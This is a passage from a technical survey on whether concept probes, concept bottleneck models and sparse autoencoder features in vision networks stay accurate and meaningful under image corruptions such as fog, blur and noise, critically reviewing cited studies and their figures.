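| Second from last | 70.8% | 45.0% | 76.0% | 47.5% |
| Last | 70.3% | 44.0% | 74.7% | 47.7% |

In Uselis and Oh's main comparison, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100-C for ResNets. For ViTs, the differences were +1.3 and −0.2 points. The ResNet gains are a little larger than the table implies, presumably because the best layer could differ between corruptions. They are also somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer on the test images. When they used a quarter of the corrupted training images and chose the layer on separate images, the ResNet gains were 3.6 and 1.0 points.

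Activation length accounts for only part of the larger ResNet gain. Earlier layers produce up to 8,192 numbers, against 512 at the last layer, which gives a probe more to work with. But after Uselis and Oh compressed every activation to 512 numbers, the best layer on CIFAR-10-C still led the last by 4.7 points, compared with 5.4 before. The last layer also holds little of the missing information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Replacing the linear probe there with a small nonlinear network raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

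Probes trained on clean images were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C when they used the best earlier layer instead of the last, across several architectures. On CIFAR-100-C, the gain was 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the ViT. The ViT's best layer averaged 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 76% for a probe refitted to each corruption.

On clean images, accuracy generally rose with depth and was highest at or near the last layer, so choosing a layer by clean accuracy would often mean choosing one that is less robust to corruption. Uselis and Oh instead chose the layer and the training settings using labelled corrupted images, even in the zero-shot version, which an analyst with only clean images couldn't do. No single layer can be recommended, because the best layer for a given corruption often differed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. With ResNet-18,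 the second-to-last layer beat the last for every corruption when they refitted the probes, but by only about half a point to one point on average.

### Why earlier layers might hold up better

Uselis and Oh suggest that corruption moves the activations less in earlier layers. To test this, they define a sensitivity score for each layer $l$,

$$\mathrm{sens}_l = \left|\,1 - \frac{D_l(\text{clean},\text{corrupted})}{D_l(\text{clean},\text{clean})}\,\right| ,$$

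where $D_l$ is the mean squared distance between an activation from the first set and one from the second. A score of 0 means that corrupted images lie as far from the clean training images as the clean images lie from one another. Intermediate layers scored lower than the last layer. A second measure, which compares the histogram of each single number in the activation before and after corruption, gave a similar result, and layers whose histograms changed more tended to have lower probe accuracy.

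The sensitivity score can miss large changes, however. If $V$ and $V'$ are the total variances of the clean and corrupted activations and $m$ is the distance between their averages, the score equals

$$\left|\,1-\frac{V+V'+m^2}{2V}\,\right| .$$

Suppose fog cuts the variance to a quarter and moves the average so that $m^2 = \tfrac{3}{4}V$. The two changes cancel and the score is 0, even though the activations are now closer together and have a different average. The score would also be 0 if a corruption swapped the activations of cats and dogs. Probe accuracy is better evidence here because it depends on the labels.

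It's hard to predict from these class results how well concepts can be read on corrupted images. A probe for "bird" can use the outline, the pose and the sky behind, so it may still work when any one of them is lost. A direction for "blue feathers" has fewer cues to use when fog washes out the colour. Yet a simple concept such as "sky" could easily survive corruption better than a difficult class. Earlier layers might also have a larger advantage for concepts than for classes, because classifiers tend to map all images of a class close to one point. Uselis and Oh found this effect strongest in the last layer, on corrupted images too. Properties that vary within a class, such as a bird's posture, could be among the first to disappear in that layer.

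### Object detectors and driving scenes

Researchers were already concerned about the stability of concept directions in driving before anyone studied the effects of fog. In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues, most of them at the car-parts maker Continental, studied stability in three object detectors, networks that locate and label the objects in a scene. Their concepts were a person's head, torso and legs, which they cut out of photographs and pasted onto random noise.

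Averaging the activations over all positions in the image made the directions much more stable when they were refitted. On the paper's combined stability score, where 1 is best, the best layer of each detector reached 0.88 to 0.92 with averaging and 0.63 to 0.71 without it. In the detector YOLOv5, the average cosine between refits without averaging was between 0.35 and 0.71, depending on the layer. Two analysts could therefore follow the same recipe and get quite different directions for "head", so the result of a fog test on one direction might not hold for the other. The paper recommends at least 40 to 60 example images per concept.

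They came closest to testing corruption when they added slight noise to copies of each image. The sign of a concept's estimated effect stayed the same in at least 90% of cases at every layer of YOLOv5 and ResNet-50, though the size of the effect changed by up to 31%. They didn't check whether the "head" direction still detected heads in the noisy copies, and they didn't test fog, blur or darkness.

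More recent driving studies each supply part of what a direct test would need. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for concepts such as the presence of a pedestrian. They used simulated street scenes that were identical except for the concept, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the background. The probes could easily read an object's presence in all the models tested, but they quickly became less accurate as the object moved further away. Like image corruption, distance removes detail, because a pedestrian twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels. In some cases, the model answered the question wrongly even though a probe could read the concept, so a probe that stays accurate in fog wouldn't guarantee a correct answer.

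In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared 2,126 real driving images with computer-rendered copies of the same scenes. They searched for a small change to each image that would alter a frozen network's output, then added up how much of that change fell on roads, buildings, sky and other categories. Buildings mattered less in the rendered copies for all three tasks: steering, finding the drivable area and finding lane lines. The method could be applied to pairs of clear and foggy images, but it measures which parts of a scene the output depends on, not whether concept directions or probes stay accurate. The categories come from a separate segmentation network, which might make mistakes in fog.

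Suitable image pairs also exist. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) edits fog, rain and lighting into street scenes while keeping the traffic the same. It uses these images to predict when vehicle detectors will fail, but does not examine concepts inside the networks.

*DRIVE* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to real driving video frames and measures how stable the highest-ranked named concepts are. The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.10, which, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, is only slightly more than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The highest-ranked concepts could also stay the same under noise and still be wrong. For a wider range of corruptions, including fog and motion blur, the closest to a direct test is Zhang and colleagues' work on concept bottleneck models, whose scores depend largely on directions in CLIP's embedding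 space.

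## What happens to the named concepts of a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its answer only from its scores for named concepts, so a corruption can change the answer only by changing those scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the answers, the scores and the embedding that the scores come from. Two other groups had already tested CBMs on images with fog, snow and noise, but they measured only classification accuracy on those images.

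### Three models on one encoder

Zhang and colleagues' three models use the same frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder and differ mainly in their concepts. On ImageNet, DCBM has 2,048 crop concepts, while Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM share a list of 4,589 phrases. On CUB, DCBM has 1,024 crop concepts and Label-free CBM has 329 phrases. Post-hoc CBM instead uses Koh and colleagues' 112 bird attributes, each represented by an ordinary concept direction fitted to clean photographs.

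Each test photograph (50,000 from ImageNet and 5,794 from CUB) went through the frozen models clean and then under each of ten corruptions at five severities. Four corruptions come from ImageNet-C: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitate faults in a sensor or on a lens:

- random dead pixels
- salt-and-pepper noise
- scattered blobs resembling dust or droplets
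- one large covered patch
- lost scan lines
- a regular grid of missing pixels

Zhang and colleagues set the severities of these six by comparing pixels before they ran any model. The patch, for example, covers 2% of the picture at severity 1 and 30% at severity 5. At severity 5, the sensor faults are often harsher than the four standard corruptions.

### From the embedding to the answer

These are the averages over the ten corruptions at severity 5, with ImageNet first and CUB second.

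| | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 70% / 76% | 75% / 75% | 72% / 78% |
| Cosine of clean and corrupted embedding | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Images whose top concept changed | 91% / 100% | 83% / 94% | 82% / 89% |
| Overlap of the top five concepts (Jaccard) | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Rank correlation of all concepts | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
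| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27% / 16% | 35% / 23% | 32% / 29% |

Gaussian noise lowered accuracy the most for every model on both datasets, leaving it at 5% to 9% on ImageNet. Covering a patch of the image lowered accuracy the least on ImageNet, where it stayed between 47% and 54%.

The rankings here use the standardised concept scores before the head applies its weights, whereas the explanation shown to a user ranks the weighted contributions. In Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM, only about 1% of the head's weights are non-zero, or roughly 46 of the 4,589 concepts for an average ImageNet class. The top-scoring concept may therefore have no weight for the predicted class, and the list a user reads could be either more or less stable than the rankings here.

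The next table follows Label-free CBM on ImageNet through motion blur and fog. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.5%.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur: embedding cosine | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Motion blur: top concept changed | 55% | 65% | 78% | 87% | 91% |
| Motion blur: rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur: accuracy | 65% | 58% | 44% | 28% | 20% |
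| Fog: embedding cosine | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fog: top concept changed | 58% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 84% |
| Fog: rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fog: accuracy | 64% | 61% | 55% | 49% | 36% |

Fog does slightly more damage than blur at severity 1 but much less at severity 5. This fits how the fog is simulated, since most of the contrast loss already occurs at the mildest setting. The bird attributes in Post-hoc CBM behaved similarly on CUB. Accuracy fell from 78% to 42% in the thickest fog (rank correlation 0.62) and to 16% under the strongest blur (rank correlation 0.38).

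Even a patch covering only 2% of the picture changed the top concept in 47% to 48% of ImageNet images. A patch that small can rarely have hidden what the top concept names. Some of these changes will be harmless swaps between near-synonyms with almost equal scores, but nobody has counted how many.

### One cockatoo, and the softmax

Zhang and colleagues trace the effect on a single photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. Unlike the other two models, DCBM passes its concept scores through a softmax before standardising them, which turns the 2,048 scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Equal scores would each be 1/2048, or about $4.9\times10^{-4}$. The top concept scored $6.6\times10^{-4}$ on the clean photograph. Random dead pixels at severity 3 (7% of all pixels) lowered this to $5.8\times10^{-4}$.

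That is a fall of 12%. But this concept's value hardly varies from one clean photograph to the next, with a standard deviation of only $3\times10^{-5}$, so the fall amounts to

$$\frac{6.6\times10^{-4}-5.8\times10^{-4}}{3\times10^{-5}}\approx 2.7$$

standard deviations. The standardised score that the head receives dropped from +4.4 to +1.6 (the small mismatch comes from rounding). Since the head's weights are fixed, the concept's contribution to the cockatoo class shrank by the same proportion, almost two thirds, and the model answered "American egret".

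Zhang and colleagues blame the softmax for DCBM's heavier reordering. It squeezes 2,048 nearly equal scores into a tiny range, and dividing by that tiny range magnifies shifts that look negligible. The arithmetic is right, but the size of the numbers can't be the whole explanation, because standardising removes the units. When the scores $s_k$ of $K$ concepts are nearly equal, the softmax is almost a straight line,

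$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\,(1+s_k-\bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score of all the concepts. Standardising $p_k$ cancels the factor $1/K$, much as it would cancel a switch from metres to kilometres. What remains is $\bar{s}$, which ties the concepts together: a concept's value can fall because the others rose, even if the photograph resembles that concept as much as before. Each concept has its own spread, so a shift in $\bar{s}$ can also change the order.

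It is unclear how much of the difference this coupling explains. DCBM also builds its concepts from image crops, some of them small and blurry, whereas the other two models use phrases or labelled attributes, so the gap in the first table could come from the coupling or from the type of concept. The softmax does hide the change from anyone who monitors only the overall size of the concept scores, because the scores always sum to 1.

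### Is the embedding really preserved?

Zhang and colleagues describe the embedding's direction as largely preserved and conclude that the encoder does not amplify the reordering. On ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted embeddings was at least 0.59 for every corruption, with the lowest value under severe Gaussian noise. But unrelated MSCOCO photographs averaged 0.47 in *Mind the Gap*, so the value for severe Gaussian noise is only 0.12 above that level and 0.41 below a perfect match.

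The correction used earlier for the average corruption, $(\cos-0.47)/(1-0.47)$, can be applied to each corruption separately. If a model's concept directions are spread evenly through the embedding space, the correlation between a photograph's clean and corrupted concept scores should roughly equal this corrected cosine. The estimate therefore shows how much reordering to expect from a concept layer that adds none of its own. For Label-free CBM on ImageNet at severity 5:

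| Corruption | Cosine | Expected correlation | Measured rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Motion blur | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Fog | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Covered patch | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The other four corruptions fit about as well. In this model, the shift in the embedding seems enough to explain the reordering, without any amplification in the concept layer. DCBM's correlations were mostly lower than expected, by up to 0.12, so something in that model adds to the reordering.

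The fit depends on the baseline, and published baselines differ. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives an average of around 0.3 for photographs from the same collection, falling to zero after centring. With a baseline of 0.3, the expected correlation under Gaussian noise would be 0.41, far above what Zhang and colleagues measured. Neither baseline comes from ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 activations, like CLIP embeddings, have a shared offset. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between cluster centres of DINOv2 activations was 0.298 before centring and almost exactly zero afterwards.

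The estimate also assumes that corruption doesn't shift the average embedding, which is doubtful. *Mint* (2025) tested CLIP on CIFAR-100-C under 15 corruptions and found that stronger corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike, whether or not the images show the same class. If fog moves all embeddings in a common direction, the scores of the same few concepts should rise in every foggy photograph, and quite different pictures would start to get similar explanations. A more informative measurement than the cosine would be how often a corrupted photograph's embedding is still closer to that of its own clean copy than to those of other clean photographs.

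Even a cosine well above the baseline doesn't show which content survived. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, compared photographs of cats and dogs using the same version of CLIP as Zhang and colleagues. The cosines of same-animal pairs overlapped heavily with those of cat–dog pairs, even though the encoder could distinguish the animals. With 16 example photographs of each, it classified 99.7% of the images correctly. Herzog and Wang argue that the overlap is normal because an embedding also records everything else in the picture, all of which may be the same for a cat and a dog. Similarly, a foggy photograph could keep a high cosine because its background is still visible, even if the bird's colours are lost. In Zhang and colleagues' results, severity-5 fog and severity-5 scattered blobs both left a cosine of 0.75, but Label-free CBM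 classified 36% of the foggy images correctly and 48% of the spotted ones.

### How much damage does the concept layer add?

In Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM, each concept score is a projection $w_k\cdot a$ of the embedding $a$. Standardising it with the clean average $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ and applying the head's weights $W_{c,k}$ are linear steps too, so the score of class $c$ collapses into a single projection:

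$$\sum_k W_{c,k}\,\frac{w_k\cdot a-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+b_c \;=\; u_c\cdot a+\text{constant},\qquad u_c=\sum_k\frac{W_{c,k}}{\sigma_k}\,w_k .$$

Both models are therefore linear probes on the CLIP embedding, limited to directions they can build from their concepts. The concept layer can hurt accuracy only by favouring directions that corruption disturbs more than others. A comparison with an ordinary linear probe, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the same embeddings, can show whether it does. The figures for corrupted images are averages over the ten corruptions at severity 3.

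| | ImageNet: clean, corrupted | Loss (points) | CUB: clean, corrupted | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no concepts | 79.7%, 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4%, 59.1% | 22.3 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5%, 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1%, 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0%, 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7%, 50.8% | 26.9 |
| DCBM | 69.8%, 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8%, 35.1% | 40.7 |

On ImageNet, a probe with no concepts lost as much accuracy as the CBMs, which suggests that corruption does not do its damage mainly in the concept layer. On CUB, all three CBMs lost 5 to 18 points more than the probe, so the choice of concepts matters there. Post-hoc CBM, whose concept directions were fitted to labelled attributes, held up best. It also had by far the fewest concepts, and either could be the reason. Retraining the head without the most easily disturbed concepts recovers part of the loss.

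Other work also suggests that the loss comes from the encoder. *BATCLIP* (2024) matched images directly to class names, with no concept layer, and found that accuracy dropped significantly as severity rose, for both ViT-B/16 and an older convolutional encoder. *Uniformity First* (2025) tried to fix this on ImageNet-C by naming the corruption in the text, as in "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]", with ten synonyms for each corruption. This did not recover the lost accuracy, and the paper concludes that CLIP can't properly encode such images. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a linear probe refitted on corrupted images might still find information that the text prompts missed.

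Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements at each stage are correlational and don't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from each stage. They also list the use of a single encoder and simulated corruptions as limitations. Nobody looked at the corrupted pictures to judge whether the concepts still applied, so readers can't tell from the tables which changes are real failures and which are correct. For Post-hoc CBM on CUB, a first check would take little work because labels already exist for all 112 attributes. An analyst could compute how well the "blue wing" score separates blue-winged birds from the others in fog, though species-level labels would limit this check.

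### Earlier tests with snow, fog and noise

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) introduces coop-CBM, a variant of an older kind of CBM that learns its concepts from human labels instead of taking them from CLIP. Coop-CBM also predicts the class directly from the layer that feeds the concepts, so that this layer also learns features useful for predicting the class. The final prediction still depends only on the concepts. A second added training term, the concept orthogonal loss, pulls together the internal representations of images that share a concept and pushes apart those of images that don't.

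They tested it on CUB, on animal photographs and on images of tumour tissue, under Gaussian noise, blur, zoom blur, snow, fog, brightness and contrast. The CUB accuracies include these:

| | Clean | Snow | Fog | Average of seven corruptions | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no concepts | 82.3% | 60.1% | 74.1% | 63.3% | 19.0 |
| CBM, two halves trained separately | 76.0% | 59.7% | 73.6% | 62.3% | 13.7 |
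| CBM, trained jointly | 80.1% | 60.6% | 73.8% | 63.4% | 16.7 |
| coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 61.5% | 75.8% | 64.9% | 19.2 |

The models did best under fog and brightness changes and worst under contrast changes, where every model scored between 51% and 54%. Coop-CBM led on clean images as well as corrupted ones, and it lost as many points under corruption as the standard network did. These results don't clearly support Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's view that its lead is a sign that it filters out irrelevant noise. The CBM with separately trained halves lost the fewest points, but it also had the lowest score on clean images.

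These results leave open whether the model still predicts the concepts correctly on corrupted images. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou measured concept accuracy only on clean CUB photographs, where the orthogonal loss raised it from 93.9% to 97.3% for coop-CBM. A model could reach 75.8% species accuracy in fog while getting many of the attributes wrong, because several combinations of concept scores can lead to the same species.

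Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, divide the picture before scoring any concepts. CLIP first selects the concepts that seem relevant to the image, a detector called GroundingDINO draws a box around each, and a segmentation model called SAM cuts out the region. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, then scores the concepts in each region and adds up the regions' contributions, so the explanation also gives the location of the evidence. They compared it with Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM on CIFAR-10-C. These are some of the error rates, averaged over the five severities:

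| | SEG-MIL-CBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.9% | 62.8% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 31.5% | 41.1% | 58.7% |
| Contrast | 25.7% | 33.5% | 45.9% |
| Fog | 25.4% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 35.2% | 29.1% | 39.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 17.4% | 32.1% |

SEG-MIL-CBM beat Label-free CBM on 11 of the 15 corruptions, tied on fog, and did worse on snow, brightness and pixelation. Eisenberg and colleagues treat the results as supplementary evidence and make no general claim of robustness. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues' version of Label-free CBM had an average error of about 12% on the same foggy CIFAR-10 images, less than half the rate in this comparison.

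These are errors in the predicted class; the concepts themselves were not measured. Corruption has extra ways to do harm in this design, because fog in a picture could cause errors in the detector or the segmentation model before any concept is scored. Eisenberg and colleagues checked the concepts' meaning only once, on clean CUB photographs. They matched 279 of the model's 369 concepts to CUB's attributes and tested whether the concepts that contributed most to an answer were ones that annotators had marked as present in that photograph. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100%, the model scored 18.4% and a random order scored 11.2%.

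## Do sparse autoencoder features hold up on corrupted images?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are nearly always named from clean images, so nobody knows whether a name like "blue feathers" still fits in fog. Finding out would require a test like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on concept bottleneck models, which followed each concept from a clean photograph to its corrupted copy. No one seems to have published such a test for SAE features. In August 2026, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on robustness to corruption, listed no earlier work that explains this robustness by explicitly modeling robust and non-robust features. The closest evidence comes from two studies, one of how much the set of active features changes as a whole and one of whether the features' names still fit.

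### Fine-tuning on blurred images

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how training on corrupted images changes a model internally. They fine-tuned six copies of Google's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each copy was trained on 10,000 images with one strength of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, though they didn't design the corruptions to fool the model.

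The original model classified 64.9% of new blurred images correctly. The copies fine-tuned on mild, medium and strong blur reached 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. Training on blur did little or nothing to improve accuracy on noisy images, and the same was true of training on noise and testing on blurred images. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

They then trained SAEs on the output of each model's second-to-last layer, with 32 sparse features for every number in the activation. They used these SAEs only to inspect the models, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses SAEs to guide fine-tuning. For each patch of an unseen photograph, they computed the cosine similarity between the patch's feature values before and after the photograph was blurred. The distributions of these similarities were nearly identical for the original model and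 the copy trained on strong blur, which suggests that fine-tuning had not made the features more resistant to blur.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy may not be closely tied to fundamental changes in what the model represents. Their measurement supports a narrower claim, that blur changes features about as much in the fine-tuned model as in the original. Each model has its own SAE, and they compute the cosine similarity between clean and blurred patches within each model, not between the features of the two models. Fine-tuning could have replaced half the features and produced the same distribution of cosines, as long as the new features changed about as much under blur as the old ones.

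The cosines also come from patches, whereas this model classifies from its class token, a separate list of numbers that collects information from all the patches. When Gao and colleagues applied the model's final classifier to the class token at every layer, the correct answer tended to appear at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned copies. Fine-tuning may have improved how the class token collects the information left in blurred patches, while changing the patches themselves very little. That would fit both results, but Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

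A single cosine for thousands of features can also mislead. Suppose a patch has 32 active features, one with a value of 10 and the others with a value of 1. If blur replaces all 31 weak features and leaves the strong one alone, the cosine is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+31}\approx 0.76 .$$

If all 32 features had equal values and blur replaced only 16 of them, the cosine would be 0.5, and the patch that lost more features would look more stable.

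Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mix of clean and corrupted images so that the dictionary would cover both. Their result is therefore hard to apply to the usual SAE, which is trained only on clean images. Training on blurred patches can lower the similarity between the two copies if the SAE learns a separate feature for blurred feathers, or raise it if the SAE learns one feature for both sharp and blurred feathers. They also didn't name any features or look at the images that activated them, so their results can't show whether a feature that stayed active still responded to the same thing.

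### Do the names still fit?

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) examined the features' names in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, although they built their SAEs mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained top-k SAEs with 2,048 features each on several layers of a ViT-B/16, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. To name each feature, they had OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-5.5 describe what the training images with the highest activations had in common. The prompt gave "white and brown dogs" as an example of a good description.

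They then drew three sets of 200 images: ordinary ImageNet photographs, images from datasets with unfamiliar content, and images of ImageNet's own classes that look different from the training photographs. At each layer they took the most active features and asked GPT-5.5 whether each feature's description applied to the image. A larger share of the descriptions fitted the ordinary photographs than either of the other sets. The gap was larger in later layers (they plot it but don't tabulate it).

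Later layers tend to have more abstract features, and a description of an abstract feature can be wrong in more ways. A label such as "vibrant yellow and orange colors" fits many images, corrupted or not. Karmacharya and colleagues also warn that a mismatch in a late layer may result from a change in an earlier one.

This comes closest to testing the meaning of sparse features, but it provides little evidence about fog or blur in particular. The set of familiar classes with an unfamiliar look combines simulated corruptions from ImageNet-C, photographs taken under varied lighting and camera settings from ImageNet-ES, and paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions from ImageNet-R. If each dataset supplied a third of the images, about 67 came from ImageNet-C, fewer than its 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The comparison also did not use clean and corrupted copies of the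 same photographs, so some of the gap could come from differences in the scenes.

Corruption can also mislead the judge, GPT-5.5, because it has to interpret the corrupted images too. It may reject "blue feathers" for a jay in fog even though a person could still see the blue. It may also recognise the jay by its crest and accept "blue feathers" without detecting any blue. Its instructions were to reject a description only if it clearly didn't apply, so doubtful cases probably counted as agreement and made the gap look smaller. The judge's mistakes could therefore bias the result in either direction. People would have to rate a sample of the same images to find out which way, and by how much.

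The test covers only the most active features, so it can detect a feature that responds to the wrong thing but not one that has stopped responding. Suppose fog switches off the "blue feathers" feature, and a "birds on branches" feature replaces it among the most active. The new description fits the photograph, so agreement stays perfect even though the explanation no longer includes the colour.

### Classifying unfamiliar images

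Another test of sparse features is to train a classifier on them and measure its accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using either the original embeddings from three encoders or SAE features computed from those embeddings. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using SAE features instead of the original embeddings.

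| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Pencil sketches | Hard photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Accuracy rose with SAE features in only five of the twelve tests on unfamiliar images, though Olson and colleagues conclude that these features improve generalisation. CLIP's gain on new photographs is about the same as its gain on ImageNet itself, which suggests the classifier is slightly better rather than more robust. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have raised the scores of the original embeddings.

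The evidence from language models is less favourable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on eight altered datasets, some in another language. Probes built on SAE features often generalised worse than logistic regression on the activations.

Neither study tested corrupted images, and a classifier can do well even when the features' names no longer describe what they respond to. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) looked at the features more directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. For each class, they counted how many of the most important sparse features two styles shared. Models trained on more varied styles generalised better to sketches and clip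 art, and the overlap between styles rose by 3.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

In Kempf and colleagues' models, better accuracy came with more shared features, while Gao and colleagues found better accuracy without greater similarity. These results don't necessarily conflict. Kempf and colleagues trained whole encoders on varied styles and examined the final embedding, whereas Gao and colleagues adjusted an already trained model with 10,000 images and examined its patches. It could also matter that a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog are different pictures rather than two copies of the same one.

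### When the SAE cannot describe the activation

A sparse feature can change under corruption even if the encoder still represents the concept well. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations in its training data, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this objective does not guarantee how its features behave on other data. If fog moves an activation outside the range seen in training, the SAE's features may describe it poorly.

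The usual measure of this is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\|a-\mu\|^2},$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\mu$ is the average activation in the training data. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction. Above 1, the SAE does worse than if it ignored the image and always returned the average.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) show that an SAE can reconstruct activations badly even when the photographs are uncorrupted. They trained one SAE on CLIP activations from three datasets together: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and the bird photographs of CUB. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.93 on CUB. Only about 6,000 of the training images came from CUB, compared with some 150,000 from the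 other two datasets.

They then used the features to adjust CLIP's predictions by strengthening those active in each image. This raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but lowered it by 3.0 to 5.8 points on CUB. On photographs of aircraft, which were not in the SAE's training data, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.6%. With an SAE trained on aircraft photographs, it rose to 27.7% instead. CLIP's embeddings evidently contained useful information about the aircraft that the first SAE captured poorly.

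The same could happen with fog. A fall in "blue feathers" might mean that the encoder no longer represents the colour or that the SAE can no longer express it. Reporting the FVU for clean and corrupted images and fitting a linear probe for the same concept would both help to tell these apart. The probe might well do better even on clean images. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a linear classifier on the original activations reached an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 when classifying Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for a top-k SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE, although the linear classifier and the SAE combinations didn't get the same supervision.

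*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs activate more sparse features in transformers, including the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and often raise the reconstruction error. The number of active features can increase in an SAE with an L1 penalty, but not in a top-k SAE, which always keeps the same number. For top-k SAEs, an analyst would have to look at the error or at which features are active.

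Part of the problem may be that an SAE computes its feature values in one quick step, which may not give the best description its dictionary allows. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs*, using artificial activations with known features. They kept a trained dictionary fixed and searched for the best feature values for each activation separately. For a ReLU SAE with a dictionary of 3,072 features, this raised the average correlation with the true values from 0.833 to 0.975. With 12,288 features, where the SAE had learned a poor dictionary, the correlation rose only from 0.157 to 0.168.

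*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that separate searches have a similar advantage when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. A jay in fog may be such a combination for an encoder trained on jays and on fog, but not on the two together.

Searching separately for each image doesn't guarantee stable features, though. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found that sparse descriptions of handwritten digits can change greatly when the image changes slightly. The analysis traces this to active dictionary entries that nearly cancel when one combines them. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98. The distance between them is

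$$\sqrt{2-2(0.98)}=0.2 ,$$

so an activation that lies on one direction has to move by only a fifth of its length to reach the other. The activation has hardly turned, but one feature has gone silent and another has taken over. If both represent blue plumage, no meaning is lost, and yet the cosine between the two sets of feature values has dropped from 1 to 0. Large dictionaries often contain such near-duplicates, so Gao and colleagues' similarities could overstate the change in meaning.

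### Different dictionaries from the same data

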